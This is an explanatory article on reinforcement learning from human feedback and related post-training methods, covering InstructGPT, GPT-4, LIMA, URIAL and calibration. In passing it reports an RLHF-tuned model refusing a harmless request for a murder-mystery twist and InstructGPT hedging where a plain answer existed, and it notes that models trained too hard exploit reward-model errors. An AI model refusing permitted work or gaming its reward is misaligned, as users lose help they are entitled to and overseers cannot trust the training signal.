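# Reinforcement learning from human feedback: what chat models gain in reliability and lose in range

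## What do a base model, RLHF, reliability and breadth mean?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Raters compare answers to the same request, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that the second model scores highly. OpenAI applied the method to its InstructGPT models in 2022 and to ChatGPT later that year, and it became a standard step in turning a program that continues text into an assistant that answers questions. Assistants trained this way behave more dependably than the text predictors they are built from, but their answers tend to resemble one another.

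TWiT's *Here's Why AI Sounds So Generic* (2026) describes a small test from October 2026 that illustrates both effects. The presenter, Mikah Sargent, opened five new ChatGPT chats, with personalisation off and GPT-6 on its High thinking setting, and asked in each for a short text to a friend called Sam cancelling dinner that night. All five replies apologised and cancelled. Three contained the words "I need to cancel dinner tonight", and the other two were identical. Sargent then asked for the capital of Australia in five more new chats and got Canberra every time.

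Consistent replies are useful when a question has one correct answer, such as the capital of Australia. They are a limitation for the dinner text, because a user who finds the first draft stiff and asks again gets much the same draft. The test is only an illustration. Five chats cannot show why the replies agreed, as TWiT points out, and Sargent had no version of GPT-6 without assistant training for comparison.

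### Base models, sampling and temperature

A language model handles text in tokens, pieces about the size of a short word or part of a longer one. In pretraining, developers run a very large body of text through the model, most of it from the web, and adjust the model so that it gives more probability to whichever token actually came next. The product of this stage, before any training to act as an assistant, is a base model. Given a prompt x, it assigns a probability to every possible continuation y, one token at a time:

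P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

A base model predicts how a text will continue, and an answer is only one kind of continuation. After "What is the capital of France?", a reference page would probably continue with "Paris" and a quiz sheet with more questions. Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the quiz-style continuation as typical base-model behaviour, with the model going on to ask for the capitals of Germany and Italy. On a forum, someone might tell the poster to look it up, and someone else might then object to the rudeness. A base model spreads its probability over all of these continuations because each is a reasonable prediction.

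Real outputs look much like this. Lambert prompted the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, with the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplied George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant that the Allen Institute for AI built on Llama 3.1, gave the name and the dates of Bush's two terms and stopped. The base model also produced the correct name, but it had not been trained to treat the prompt as a request for that fact alone. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, made the same point about the older GPT-3 in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). Asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 might produce theories of gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because it continues the request as if it were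 "text on a random webpage".

Software generates text by drawing one token at random according to the model's probabilities, adding it to the prompt and repeating. This is called sampling, and it is why the same prompt can yield different answers. A setting called temperature, T, changes the probabilities before each draw. The software divides the model's raw token scores by T before converting them to probabilities, so T = 1 leaves the model's distribution unchanged. If three candidate tokens have probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent at T = 1, they have roughly 78, 20 and 2 per cent at T = 0.5, and roughly 47, 33 and 19 per cent at T = 2. The top-ranked token is the same at every temperature, and its probability approaches 100 per cent as T approaches zero.

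Small differences at each token add up over a whole reply. If every token in a twelve-token message has a probability of 0.9, the exact message turns up in about 28 per cent of draws. If every token has a probability of 0.5, it turns up about once in 4,000. Word-for-word repeats in a handful of chats therefore suggest a model whose choices are nearly settled at each step. (For GPT-6 the arithmetic is looser, since it generates some reasoning before the reply, and that reasoning can vary.)

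### RLHF step by step

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, using a method that later work builds on. They hired about 40 contractors as labellers and took most of their prompts from requests that customers had sent to OpenAI.

It begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate demonstrations, which were example answers that labellers wrote for about 13,000 prompts. SFT uses the same next-token objective as pretraining, but on a much narrower kind of text, in which an answer always follows a question. The forum quarrel loses most of its probability at this stage, before anyone has chosen between two answers.

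Labellers then ranked between four and nine of the models' answers to each of a further 33,000 prompts, from best to worst. Ranking saves effort because an ordering of four answers gives six pairwise comparisons, and an ordering of nine gives 36. Labellers agreed with one another on about 73 per cent of comparisons.

The researchers used these pairs to train the reward model, a language model altered to output a single number r for a prompt and an answer. The link between numbers and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, an older statistical model of pairwise contests:

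P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time. A lead of one point gives the better answer a 73 per cent chance of winning, and a lead of two points gives it 88 per cent. Training adjusts the rewards to make the labellers' choices as probable as possible. Only differences between rewards matter, so adding ten points to every answer would change nothing. The comparison format also discards information. If half the labellers love answer A and the other half love answer B, the two answers get the same score, as they would if everyone were indifferent.

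Reinforcement learning is the last step. The model generates answers to 31,000 more prompts, this time with no human labels, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) shifts probability towards the answers that score well. Write π for the model in training and π_ref for a frozen reference copy. The training then seeks to maximise

expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

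KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of the logarithm of π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) over answers that the trained model produces. It is zero only when the two models give every answer the same probability. The weight β sets how strongly training penalizes divergence from the reference, so a larger β keeps the trained model closer to it. Ouyang and colleagues applied this penalty at every token. They used it because the reward model only estimates what people like, and a model trained too hard to raise its score ends up exploiting the errors in that estimate.

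A two-answer example shows what β does. Suppose the reference model gives two answers equal chances, and the first earns one point more than the second. Moving to a 90:10 split raises expected reward by 0.4 and produces a KL of about 0.37. With β = 0.1, the penalty is under 0.04, far less than the gain. With β = 1, the penalty cancels nearly the whole gain, and the best split is milder, about 73:27. In general, the objective has an exact solution, which reweights the reference model's probabilities. In InstructGPT, the reference was the SFT model, not the base model, so the KL penalty did not directly protect anything that imitating the demonstrations had already removed.

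### DPO, verifiable rewards and the pipelines of 2025 and 2026

Direct preference optimization (DPO), published in May 2023, aims at the same objective with fewer parts. It has no separate reward model, and in its standard form the model generates nothing during training. For each pair of answers, the method takes the trained model's probability for the preferred answer relative to the reference model's, does the same for the rejected answer, and pushes the first ratio above the second. The loss for one pair is

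−log σ( β log [π(preferred) / π_ref(preferred)] − β log [π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)] )

which is the Bradley-Terry formula with β times a log-ratio standing where the reward used to be. Lambert credits DPO with lowering the barrier to experiments with preference training, and Meta's Llama 3 Instruct and Tülu 3 are among the models that used it. A study of a "preference-trained" open model may well be a study of DPO, in which case its findings do not automatically carry over to RLHF with a reward model.

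Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) scores the model's answers with a program instead of human judgement. The model attempts each problem several times, and training raises the probability of the attempts that pass. If the problem is to sum the primes below 20, the program checks that the answer is 77; if the problem is to write code, it runs tests. When every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds, there is no contrast to learn from, so many teams keep only problems that the starting model solves between 20 and 80 per cent of the time. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) conclude from a small controlled setting that success depends on whether the base model already gives the desired behaviour enough probability. Many RLVR runs also leave out the KL penalty, because a checker is harder to exploit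 than a reward model. The training objective then does not explicitly penalise drifting from the starting model.

Developers now combine these methods, and everything they do after pretraining to shape the assistant is called post-training. Four documented cases show how quickly the recipes have changed.

| Model | Order of post-training | Where the signal comes from |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | SFT, reward model, RLHF | Human demonstrations and rankings |
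| Tülu 3 (2024) | SFT on about 1 million examples, DPO on about 1 million pairs, RLVR on about 10,000 prompts | Mostly synthetic examples, preference pairs, answer checkers |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | SFT on over 100,000 reasoning samples, large-scale RLVR, SFT on about 800,000 samples, mixed reinforcement learning | Filtered model outputs, answer checkers, preference reward models |
| DeepSeek-V4 (2026) | SFT and reinforcement learning for separate specialists, then distillation into one model | Answer checkers, an AI judge with rubrics, a small set of human annotations |

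Distillation, in the last row, means training one model to match the token probabilities of others. According to the technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the teachers were more than ten specialist models in fields such as mathematics and coding. The final model wrote its own answers and learned from the teachers' probabilities at each token. This stage replaced the mixed reinforcement learning that had been the last stage of DeepSeek's previous pipeline.

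The same report shows how much the role of human raters has shrunk. For tasks that no program can check, DeepSeek gave up conventional reward models and had the model itself judge answers against rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good response. For a request to suggest artefacts for a museum exhibit, a rubric might require exactly five objects, each from a different culture. In the general method, as described in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), an AI judge assesses each criterion and the results are combined into one reward, so training depends heavily on the quality of the judge.

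Cost explains much of the shift to AI feedback. Lambert estimates that a comparison costs a dollar or more from a human and less than a cent from an AI model. His rule of thumb is that human preference data is noisier but less biased than AI preference data. This matters for variety because disagreements among many raters partly cancel out, while a single judge's bias pushes every answer the same way. But Lambert reports that companies still regard human data as a substantial advantage.

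Researchers disagree about how much all this training adds to a base model. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) suggested that RLHF "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that users found hard to bring out by prompting, and noted that the procedure used less than 2 per cent of the compute and data of pretraining. Lambert has long argued a similar view but now expects it to hold only for lighter recipes. Reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1 took about 147,000 GPU-hours, roughly 5 per cent of the 2.8 million used for pretraining, and the share has been rising. The makers of the leading closed models do not publish full recipes, so nobody outside OpenAI can trace Sargent's five dinner texts to RLHF rather than SFT, RLVR or distillation.

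### Reliability, predictability, diversity and range

Reliability is how often a single answer does what the user needs, across users, wordings and repeated attempts. Predictability is how similarly a model behaves from one attempt to the next, whether or not it is right. A model that named Sydney as the capital of Australia in every chat would be predictable but unreliable on that question. Sargent's five answers of "Canberra" are evidence of predictability. Because Canberra is correct, they are also evidence of reliability, but only for one wording from one user.

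Output diversity is how much repeated answers to the same prompt differ, which researchers can score by wording or by meaning. Range, or breadth, is the set of styles, views and answers that a model can produce with suitable prompting. The second half of Sargent's test shows the difference. He added to the request that work had run late, Thursday was free, the tone should be warm and casual, and the text should stay under 25 words without emoji. All three new replies gave the reason, offered Thursday and kept to the limits. He then pasted in two sample messages in a clipped style, and the next three replies used that style. Two of those three were again identical: "Work ran late. Can't do dinner tonight. Sorry. Thursday instead." Diversity stayed low for a given prompt, but changing the prompt produced a message quite unlike the first five.

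Low diversity of this kind is usually called mode collapse. The model's answers concentrate on one or a few of many acceptable ones. Steerability is how faithfully a model adopts a style or viewpoint when prompted to. A model can show mode collapse by default and still be steerable, in which case the loss mainly affects users who do not know what to ask for.

In mathematics and coding, where a program can mark the answers, researchers often study the trade-off between reliability and breadth using pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. For example, on a set of ten problems, model A might solve six on every attempt and never solve the other four, while model B has a 30 per cent chance of solving each problem on each attempt. With one attempt per problem (pass@1), A scores 60 per cent and B 30. With three attempts, B's chance of solving a problem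 at least once is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent, which is already higher than A's score. With ten attempts, B reaches 97 per cent, while A remains at 60.

Which model is better depends on whether there is a way to pick out the correct attempt from several. If a program can test ten candidate solutions and keep the one that works, B is far more useful. A person who asks once and acts on the reply is better off with A, at least on the six problems it can solve. For software agents that must succeed every time, Lambert points to a stricter measure, pass^k, which counts a problem as solved only if all k attempts succeed. At k = 3, A still scores 60 per cent, while B scores below 3 per cent.

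## Why is the base model not given to users as it is, and what does RLHF improve?

A base model answers a question only when the prompt makes an answer the most likely continuation, and most users do not write prompts with that in mind. This was OpenAI's main stated reason for tuning GPT-4 before releasing it in 2023. Its launch post said the pretraining text included correct and incorrect solutions to math problems, strong and weak reasoning, and contradictory statements. A model trained to predict all of it can respond to a question in many ways the user did not intend. According to the post, the base model needed prompt engineering (careful wording and layout of the prompt) "to even know that it should answer the questions".

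Specialists also found GPT-4's base model hard to use effectively, according to a footnote in OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety document that accompanied the model. Before the release, OpenAI had recruited more than 50 experts in fields such as cybersecurity, biological risk and law to probe GPT-4 for dangerous behaviour. Because they had trouble with the base model, the card concentrates on an early version tuned to follow instructions and on the version that OpenAI launched. The experts' findings therefore reveal little about what a skilled prompter could get out of the base model.

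Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, list the usual ways base models fail users: the models repeat the question, add further questions, give background instead of an answer, or answer incoherently or unhelpfully. An example from the InstructGPT paper shows the second failure. Given a French prompt for a short story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more writing assignments in French, while InstructGPT produced a story about a frog.

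OpenAI also had commercial reasons. It sold access to GPT-3 through an API, which lets other companies' software send prompts to the model. Customers had to work to get useful results. In January 2022, after more than a year of beta testing, OpenAI made InstructGPT the default on that service. The new model gave a usable reply to Leike's Moon-landing request. According to Axios, it answered that people went to the Moon, took pictures and sent them back for everyone to see.

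Ouyang and colleagues trace the problem to the training objective. A base model is trained to predict the next token on a web page, which is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. A bigger model can therefore get better at prediction without getting better at following instructions. Their experiments with InstructGPT tested how much human feedback could improve the way a model follows instructions.

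### InstructGPT's results

The researchers trained InstructGPT in three sizes, with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Each had the same architecture as the GPT-3 model of its size and differed only because it was trained further on data from the team's roughly 40 labellers. For the main test, labellers compared answers to prompts from customers whose data the team had kept out of training.

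When both models had 175 billion parameters, labellers preferred InstructGPT's answer to GPT-3's 85 per cent of the time (±3 points). They even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, so for this kind of work a small amount of human feedback improved the answers more than a hundredfold increase in size did.

A base model with a good prompt is a fairer comparison, so Ouyang and colleagues also tested GPT-3 with a few-shot prefix, a piece of text containing examples of instructions and good responses. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for the best prefix, and the team kept the one that scored highest with the reward model. Labellers still preferred InstructGPT 71 per cent of the time, give or take 4 points.

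Win rates are an imperfect guide to reliability. A model could win 85 per cent of comparisons by being slightly more polite each time, even if both answers were adequate or both were useless. The labellers' yes-or-no judgements of single answers come closer to measuring what a user cares about. In these judgements, InstructGPT more often attempted the right task, kept to explicit limits such as a maximum number of paragraphs, and used language suitable for a customer assistant.

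InstructGPT also invented fewer facts than GPT-3 in closed-domain tasks, such as summarising a document, where the answer should contain only information from the input. GPT-3 added unsupported information in 41 per cent of cases and InstructGPT in 21 per cent. That is a large improvement, but a user who needed accurate summaries would still have had to check each one.

A programming example is one of the few that show how consistently the models behave between runs. The prompt showed a short function and asked what one of its lists was for. GPT-3 answered about half the time. In other runs, it might treat the prompt as an exam paper and write four multiple-choice options. InstructGPT answered such questions more dependably, although its published answer was not quite correct. Training had made the model more likely to attempt an answer, but reliability also requires the answer to be correct.

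The safety results were mixed. On RealToxicityPrompts, a set of text openings that can lead to offensive continuations, InstructGPT produced about 25 per cent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for a respectful response. Without that request, the advantage disappeared. When the researchers asked for the most biased output possible, InstructGPT was more toxic than GPT-3. The training had mostly improved obedience to the prompt, which reduces harm only if the user wants less of it. On Winogender and CrowS-Pairs, two tests for social stereotypes, InstructGPT was not significantly better than GPT-3.

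The people whose judgements produced the headline figures had also written and ranked the training data, so InstructGPT might simply have learned their tastes. Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group of labellers who had produced none of that data, and this group preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. The test prompts could also have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, because customers had written them for early InstructGPT models. However, InstructGPT was also preferred on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3. Both checks still covered a narrow range of people and prompts, since both groups of labellers came from the same suppliers, all the customers were OpenAI's, and over 96 per cent of the prompts were in English.

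InstructGPT also still made some simple mistakes. It often accepted false premises. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories before conceding that no scientific evidence supported them. It struggled with requests that combined several constraints, such as ten films from the 1930s set in France. It also hedged when a plain answer was available. The researchers suspected that this was because they had told labellers to reward humility about uncertain claims, and the reward model had generalised that preference too widely.

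### What SFT contributed and what reinforcement learning added

InstructGPT went through both SFT and RLHF, so its win over GPT-3 cannot be credited to reinforcement learning alone. When Ouyang and colleagues compared the intermediate versions, plain GPT-3 did worst, GPT-3 with the few-shot prefix did better, the SFT model did better still, and the models trained with reinforcement learning did best.

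Under the Bradley-Terry formula, InstructGPT's 85 per cent win rate against GPT-3 corresponds to a lead of about 1.7 points, and its 71 per cent win rate against GPT-3 with a well-chosen prompt corresponds to a lead of about 0.9. The prompt therefore closes nearly half the gap between the two models, and SFT and reinforcement learning together account for the rest. This is a rough estimate because it assumes that a single scale can describe all the labellers' preferences.

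The SFT share depended considerably on the choice of demonstrations, and matching the work customers wanted mattered more than the number of examples. The team also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two public collections, FLAN and T0, which rewrite academic language tasks as instructions. Both models did slightly worse than the SFT model, which was trained on about 13,000 prompts. Academic collections favour tasks that are easy to mark, such as classification, whereas about 57 per cent of the customers' requests called for open-ended writing.

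For the 175-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning used 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, compared with 4.9 for SFT and 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. One petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at a thousand trillion operations per second. Reinforcement learning may improve on SFT because SFT shows the model only good answers. Reinforcement learning scores answers that the model itself generates, including its typical mistakes, and can make those mistakes less likely. Kirk and colleagues later found that RLHF also generalises to unfamiliar inputs better than SFT does.

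SFT did appear to have one advantage, since the SFT model was the least toxic of those tested on the toxicity prompts. But labellers also liked its continuations least, and the researchers thought it might be producing very short or broken text. Writing very little would make it easier to avoid toxic output.

### The alignment tax

Training on customers' requests made the model worse at some other tasks. After reinforcement learning, it scored below GPT-3 on several public benchmarks, including SQuADv2 and DROP, which test reading comprehension, and on translation. OpenAI called this loss the "alignment tax" and worried about it partly because some developers will deploy a worse-behaved model if the better-behaved one is noticeably less capable.

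The remedy was to keep some pretraining going during reinforcement learning. In this variant, called PPO-ptx, each round of training also includes a sample of the original pretraining text, and the model gets credit for predicting it well. Training then maximises

expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_SFT) + γ × average log π(pretraining text)

The first two terms are those of ordinary RLHF, with the SFT model as the reference. The third rewards accurate prediction of ordinary documents, and γ sets its weight. When γ is zero, the method is plain PPO. Unless Ouyang and colleagues specify otherwise, "InstructGPT" in their results means the PPO-ptx version.

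PPO-ptx reduced the performance losses on all the benchmarks OpenAI examined without lowering labellers' preference for the model. The model even outperformed GPT-3 on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, but it still trailed GPT-3 on DROP, SQuADv2 and translation.

The researchers also tried what might seem a simpler solution, raising β to strengthen the KL penalty, which is meant to keep the model near its starting point. The reward fell considerably, and scores on DROP and SQuADv2 never fully recovered. Using GPT-3 as the reference instead of the SFT model gave similar results. This is probably because the KL penalty compares the two models only on answers to the training prompts. If few of those prompts call for translation or reading comprehension, the penalty puts little direct constraint on those skills, whereas the pretraining text covers a much wider range. The result is an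 early sign that keeping a model close to a reference on one set of prompts does not guarantee that it keeps its other abilities.

The alignment tax is also a reason to qualify OpenAI's claim to have preserved GPT-3's abilities. Benchmarks can show losses only in the skills they test, and none in the InstructGPT study measured how varied the model's answers were. A loss of variety would therefore not have counted as part of the tax.

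### GPT-4 before and after RLHF

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) tests more directly whether RLHF changes what a model can do. OpenAI ran the base model and the RLHF model on the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams and exam sections, from school subjects to medicine and wine. The base model averaged 73.7 per cent and the RLHF model 74.0 per cent.

The averages are nearly identical, but scores on individual exams differ more, in both directions. The RLHF model did better on 13 of the 28 exams and worse on 15. It scored 13 points higher in AP Chemistry and 13 points lower in AP Microeconomics. (AP exams are American tests for secondary-school students taking university-level courses.) Some of these differences are probably due to chance. On the AMC 12, a mathematics contest with 25 questions, a rise from 20 to 32 per cent amounts to three more correct answers. Although the averages show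 little change, OpenAI warned in its launch post that RLHF lowers exam performance unless developers work to prevent it.

The prompt's format affects how to interpret the result. OpenAI put a series of solved problems before each question, each with an explanation and a final answer in the same layout. After five solved problems, the most likely continuation is a sixth solution, so the base model's tendency to stray from the question has little effect on the result. The examples showed the model how to respond, which RLHF would otherwise have had to teach it.

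OpenAI did not make the same comparison for written answers. It tested those questions by making a simple request and sampling a response, which it thought would probably favour a model trained to follow instructions. The exam averages therefore do not measure how RLHF benefits someone who types a bare question with no solved examples above it, as most chatbot users do. They are still good evidence that RLHF added little to GPT-4's knowledge of these subjects.

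The result was different on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions with tempting false answers. The GPT-4 base model scored only slightly higher than GPT-3.5, the previous generation, but the RLHF model scored much higher. One question is whether you can teach an old dog new tricks. The familiar saying is that you can't, and a model trained on web text will assign that wording a high probability. After RLHF, GPT-4 chose the answer that you can. It still missed a question about a guitarist called Elvis who was the son of an actor, choosing Presley instead of Perkins.

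This improvement is hard to classify as either reliability or capability. GPT-4's pretraining text must have included plenty about training older dogs, so the correct answer was presumably available to the base model. RLHF changed which of two available answers the model ranked first. Users get more accurate answers, even if the model learned no new facts. The size of the gain is somewhat uncertain, because OpenAI did not check whether the RLHF data contained TruthfulQA questions. Ouyang and colleagues had found only a small improvement on the benchmark for InstructGPT, and the smallest model did slightly worse than the equivalent GPT-3.

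The GPT-4 results support a limited version of OpenAI's view that RLHF "unlocks" existing abilities. RLHF made it easier to get a correct answer from a plain request, but changed fairly little when the prompt already made correct answers easy to get. It also worsened GPT-4's calibration. If RLHF mostly makes existing abilities easier to use, a developer might get the same benefit more cheaply with a better prompt or a small set of examples.

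### LIMA and the case for a thousand examples

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) made this idea testable as the "superficial alignment hypothesis". The hypothesis holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which format to use with users. If so, a small number of good examples should be enough for that later training.

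LIMA is a version of LLaMA 65B, a base model from Meta, fine-tuned on exactly 1,000 prompts and responses. The researchers selected 750 from community sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow and wrote most of the rest themselves. The prompts covered many subjects, but the responses shared a consistent style. LIMA was trained with SFT but no reinforcement learning.

Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers with those of commercial models on 300 new prompts. They judged LIMA's answer equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43 per cent of cases and preferred GPT-4's in the other 57 per cent. Against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, they judged LIMA's answer equal or better in 65 per cent of cases. The comparison with DaVinci003 is suggestive but does not isolate the effect of RLHF, because the two models started from different base models.

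Zhou and colleagues also marked 50 of LIMA's answers against the requirements of the prompt, rating 25 excellent, 19 acceptable and six as failures. LIMA was weaker in conversation, where it stopped following the prompt within three exchanges in six of ten test dialogues. Adding 30 example dialogues to the training set cut the failures from 15 in 42 turns to one in 46. This strongly supports the claim that small amounts of data can bring out a skill, but also shows that somebody has to notice the gap and supply the right examples.

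The most relevant evidence on reliability comes from the paper's discussion, which acknowledges that LIMA was less robust than commercial products and that an unlucky draw during sampling or a hostile prompt could often produce a weak response. The main comparison used one answer per prompt from each model, so it could not show how often this happened. An average user might rate LIMA nearly as highly as a product trained with RLHF and still get a bad answer from it more often on the second or third attempt.

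### URIAL and the case for a good prompt

Lin and colleagues went further and left the base model's parameters unchanged. Their method, URIAL, puts a description of a helpful assistant and three example exchanges before the user's question. In the examples, the assistant acknowledges the question, answers in detail, often with a list, and ends with a short summary. The prefix is 1,011 tokens long and is the same for every request.

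They arrived at this by comparing tuned models with their base models, one token at a time. They generated an answer from a tuned model at temperature zero, which always takes the top-ranked token. At each position, they gave the base model the question and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the tuned model's next token. For Llama 2 7B and its chat version, which had both SFT and RLHF, the base model ranked that token first at 77.7 per cent of positions and in its top three at 92.2 per cent. The remaining differences were mostly in words that convey style or caution, such as "However", "Thank" and "cannot", and were most common near the start of an answer.

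The two models would differ more in use than these percentages suggest. At every position, the base model was given the tuned model's previous words, which it would otherwise have had to produce itself. If the two models' first choices agreed at 77.7 per cent of positions, independently each time, they would agree on all of the first ten tokens in only about 8 per cent of answers. The real figure could be lower, because disagreement is concentrated at the beginning, where a few words can determine whether the rest is an answer or another list of questions. Lin and colleagues observe that a base model can answer fluently once the reply has begun with "Thank you for asking!"

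In the URIAL paper's own evaluation, OpenAI models scored answers to 1,000 instructions from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, clarity and safety. Llama 2 70B averaged 4.74 with URIAL, against 4.67 for its RLHF version. Mistral 7B averaged 4.63 with URIAL, against 4.44 for a version trained with SFT. The smaller Llama 2 7B averaged 4.33 with URIAL, which was lower than the 4.47 for its RLHF version.

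The prefix also made the base model's answers much safer. The 70B base model scored 1.50 for safety with only a simple question-and-answer template and 4.96 with URIAL, close to the RLHF version's 5.00. The RLHF model was not always more useful, either. It refused a harmless request to suggest a twist for a murder mystery, apparently because the subject involved violence.

Lin and colleagues' evaluation provides limited evidence about reliability because they ran every model at temperature zero, which prevents bad answers caused by random sampling, and mostly tested single requests. They did not present URIAL as a complete replacement for training, which they suggested might still be needed for coding, mathematics and agents that interact with other software.

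### Later tests of prompted base models

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, tried URIAL on more models, including the GPT-4 base model, which OpenAI had let them use. They used MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations in which an AI judge scores each reply out of 10. They compared the results with tuned models released by the developers, so the differences reflect post-training as a whole, not just RLHF.

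| Model | First turn, base with URIAL | First turn, tuned | Second turn, base with URIAL | Second turn, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 6.99 | 8.06 | 5.55 | 7.21 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

With URIAL prompting, the Llama 2 70B base model, which was in the original study, again matched its tuned version on the first turn, but most of the other base models did not match theirs. Between Llama 2 and Llama 3, the first-turn score of the prompted 70B base model rose by only 0.1 points, while that of the tuned version rose by 1.6. URIAL had matched the post-training of 2023, but developers then improved their post-training.

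Base models were particularly weak on the second turn of a conversation. With URIAL, the GPT-4 base model lost almost three points between the first reply and the follow-up, while the tuned model lost nothing. This was partly because the examples in the prompt were all single exchanges. When Zhao and colleagues rewrote them as two-turn conversations, Llama 3.1 8B's second-turn score rose from 5.31 to 6.44, and three more examples raised it to 6.71, still below the tuned version's 7.73. Adding examples had limited value, as scores levelled off after 10 to 30.

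Prompts can also fail in ways that an ordinary user would find hard to diagnose. In one experiment, researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B six example questions with the answers shifted by one, so that every question had the wrong reply. The model's first-turn score fell from 7.81 to 2.13, on a scale whose minimum is 1, because it copied the pattern of irrelevant answers, as a good text predictor should. A developer could avoid such an obvious error, but a base model remains sensitive to whatever else appears in its prompt.

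Some of the clearest evidence on how tuning affects reliability comes from the same study, in which Zhao and colleagues varied the temperature and other sampling settings for Mistral 7B v0.2. At temperature zero, the base model scored 6.61 without any examples, close to the 7.00 it reached with URIAL. Without examples, its score depended heavily on the temperature. With URIAL it was steadier, but quality dropped at temperature 1 when the model could sample from all tokens. The tuned model scored about the same at every setting.

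A base model may rank a good answer first and still leave a good deal of probability on poor ones. Sampling at temperature zero avoids the poor answers, but ordinary sampling sometimes produces them. Tuning removes much of their probability, so almost any sampled answer is acceptable. It may also make unusual but good answers less likely, which would help explain why reliability and variety are hard to separate.

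The evidence therefore favours the superficial alignment hypothesis as an account of where a 2023 chatbot's knowledge came from, but the hypothesis is a much weaker argument for giving users a base model. A careful prompt can get a good first answer from a base model, but so far it has taken training to maintain that quality throughout a conversation, at ordinary sampling settings and for people who know nothing about prompting. LIMA suggests that a modest amount of SFT can provide much of this reliability. None of these studies isolates how much RLHF adds to SFT, and the ordering in the InstructGPT experiments remains more direct evidence of that.

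### How far the early results apply to newer models

Most of these figures describe models that their developers have since replaced. InstructGPT's 21 per cent rate of invented facts is from 2022 and should not be used as an estimate for an assistant in 2026. The comparisons are more useful for understanding the effect of training, provided that models are still trained in a similar way.

OpenAI (2025) still listed supervised fine-tuning and RLHF among the methods behind GPT-4.5, along with new supervision techniques. But the growth of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards has weakened the idea that post-training mainly teaches the model a format. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) attributes much of the difference between base and chat models to a narrow band of stylistic tokens, but presents evidence that reasoning ability may be less superficial. Some of the gain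 in reasoning may still be in reliability, since the base version of Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, can solve many of the relevant problems but seldom on the first attempt.

Current assistants can also handle requests that InstructGPT failed to handle. Sargent's revised dinner request set several conditions at once, and all three of GPT-6's replies met them. Three replies to one easy request are far too few to estimate a failure rate, and they don't show how much of the progress came from post-training and how much from a stronger base model.

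## When does training on human approval make a model less dependable?

Human raters usually prefer correct answers, which helps explain why RLHF made InstructGPT more useful than GPT-3. But they also like answers that sound sure, agree with them or look right at a glance, so training can make a wrong answer more likely if it has those qualities. Training also concentrates probability on fewer answers, so a user who asks again may get the same mistake.

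### Calibration

A well-calibrated model is right about 70 per cent of the time when it gives an answer 70 per cent confidence. On multiple-choice questions, researchers can read the confidence from the probabilities that the model assigns to the letters A, B, C and D. They sort these probabilities into bins and plot the share of correct answers in each bin against the confidence. Perfect calibration puts every point on the diagonal. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

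ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

OpenAI drew this plot for GPT-4 on part of MMLU, a benchmark with questions in 57 subjects. The base model had an error of 0.007, so its confidence was off by less than one percentage point on average. After post-training, the error was 0.074, and the model's probabilities were a worse guide to when it was right, although its average exam scores had hardly changed. OpenAI labelled the post-trained model's plot with the name of the PPO algorithm but attributed the loss of calibration to the post-training process, so the comparison does not separate the effect of RLHF from that of SFT.

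The RLHF objective suggests that training on human approval can make a model overconfident. Its exact solution multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by e^(r/β), where r is the reward, and then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the reference model gives answer A 60 per cent and answer B 40 per cent, and answers it gives 60 per cent are right 60 per cent of the time. If the reward model scores A one point higher and β is 0.5, training raises A to about 92 per cent. A was already the more likely answer, so the model's top answer is still right only 60 per cent of the time.

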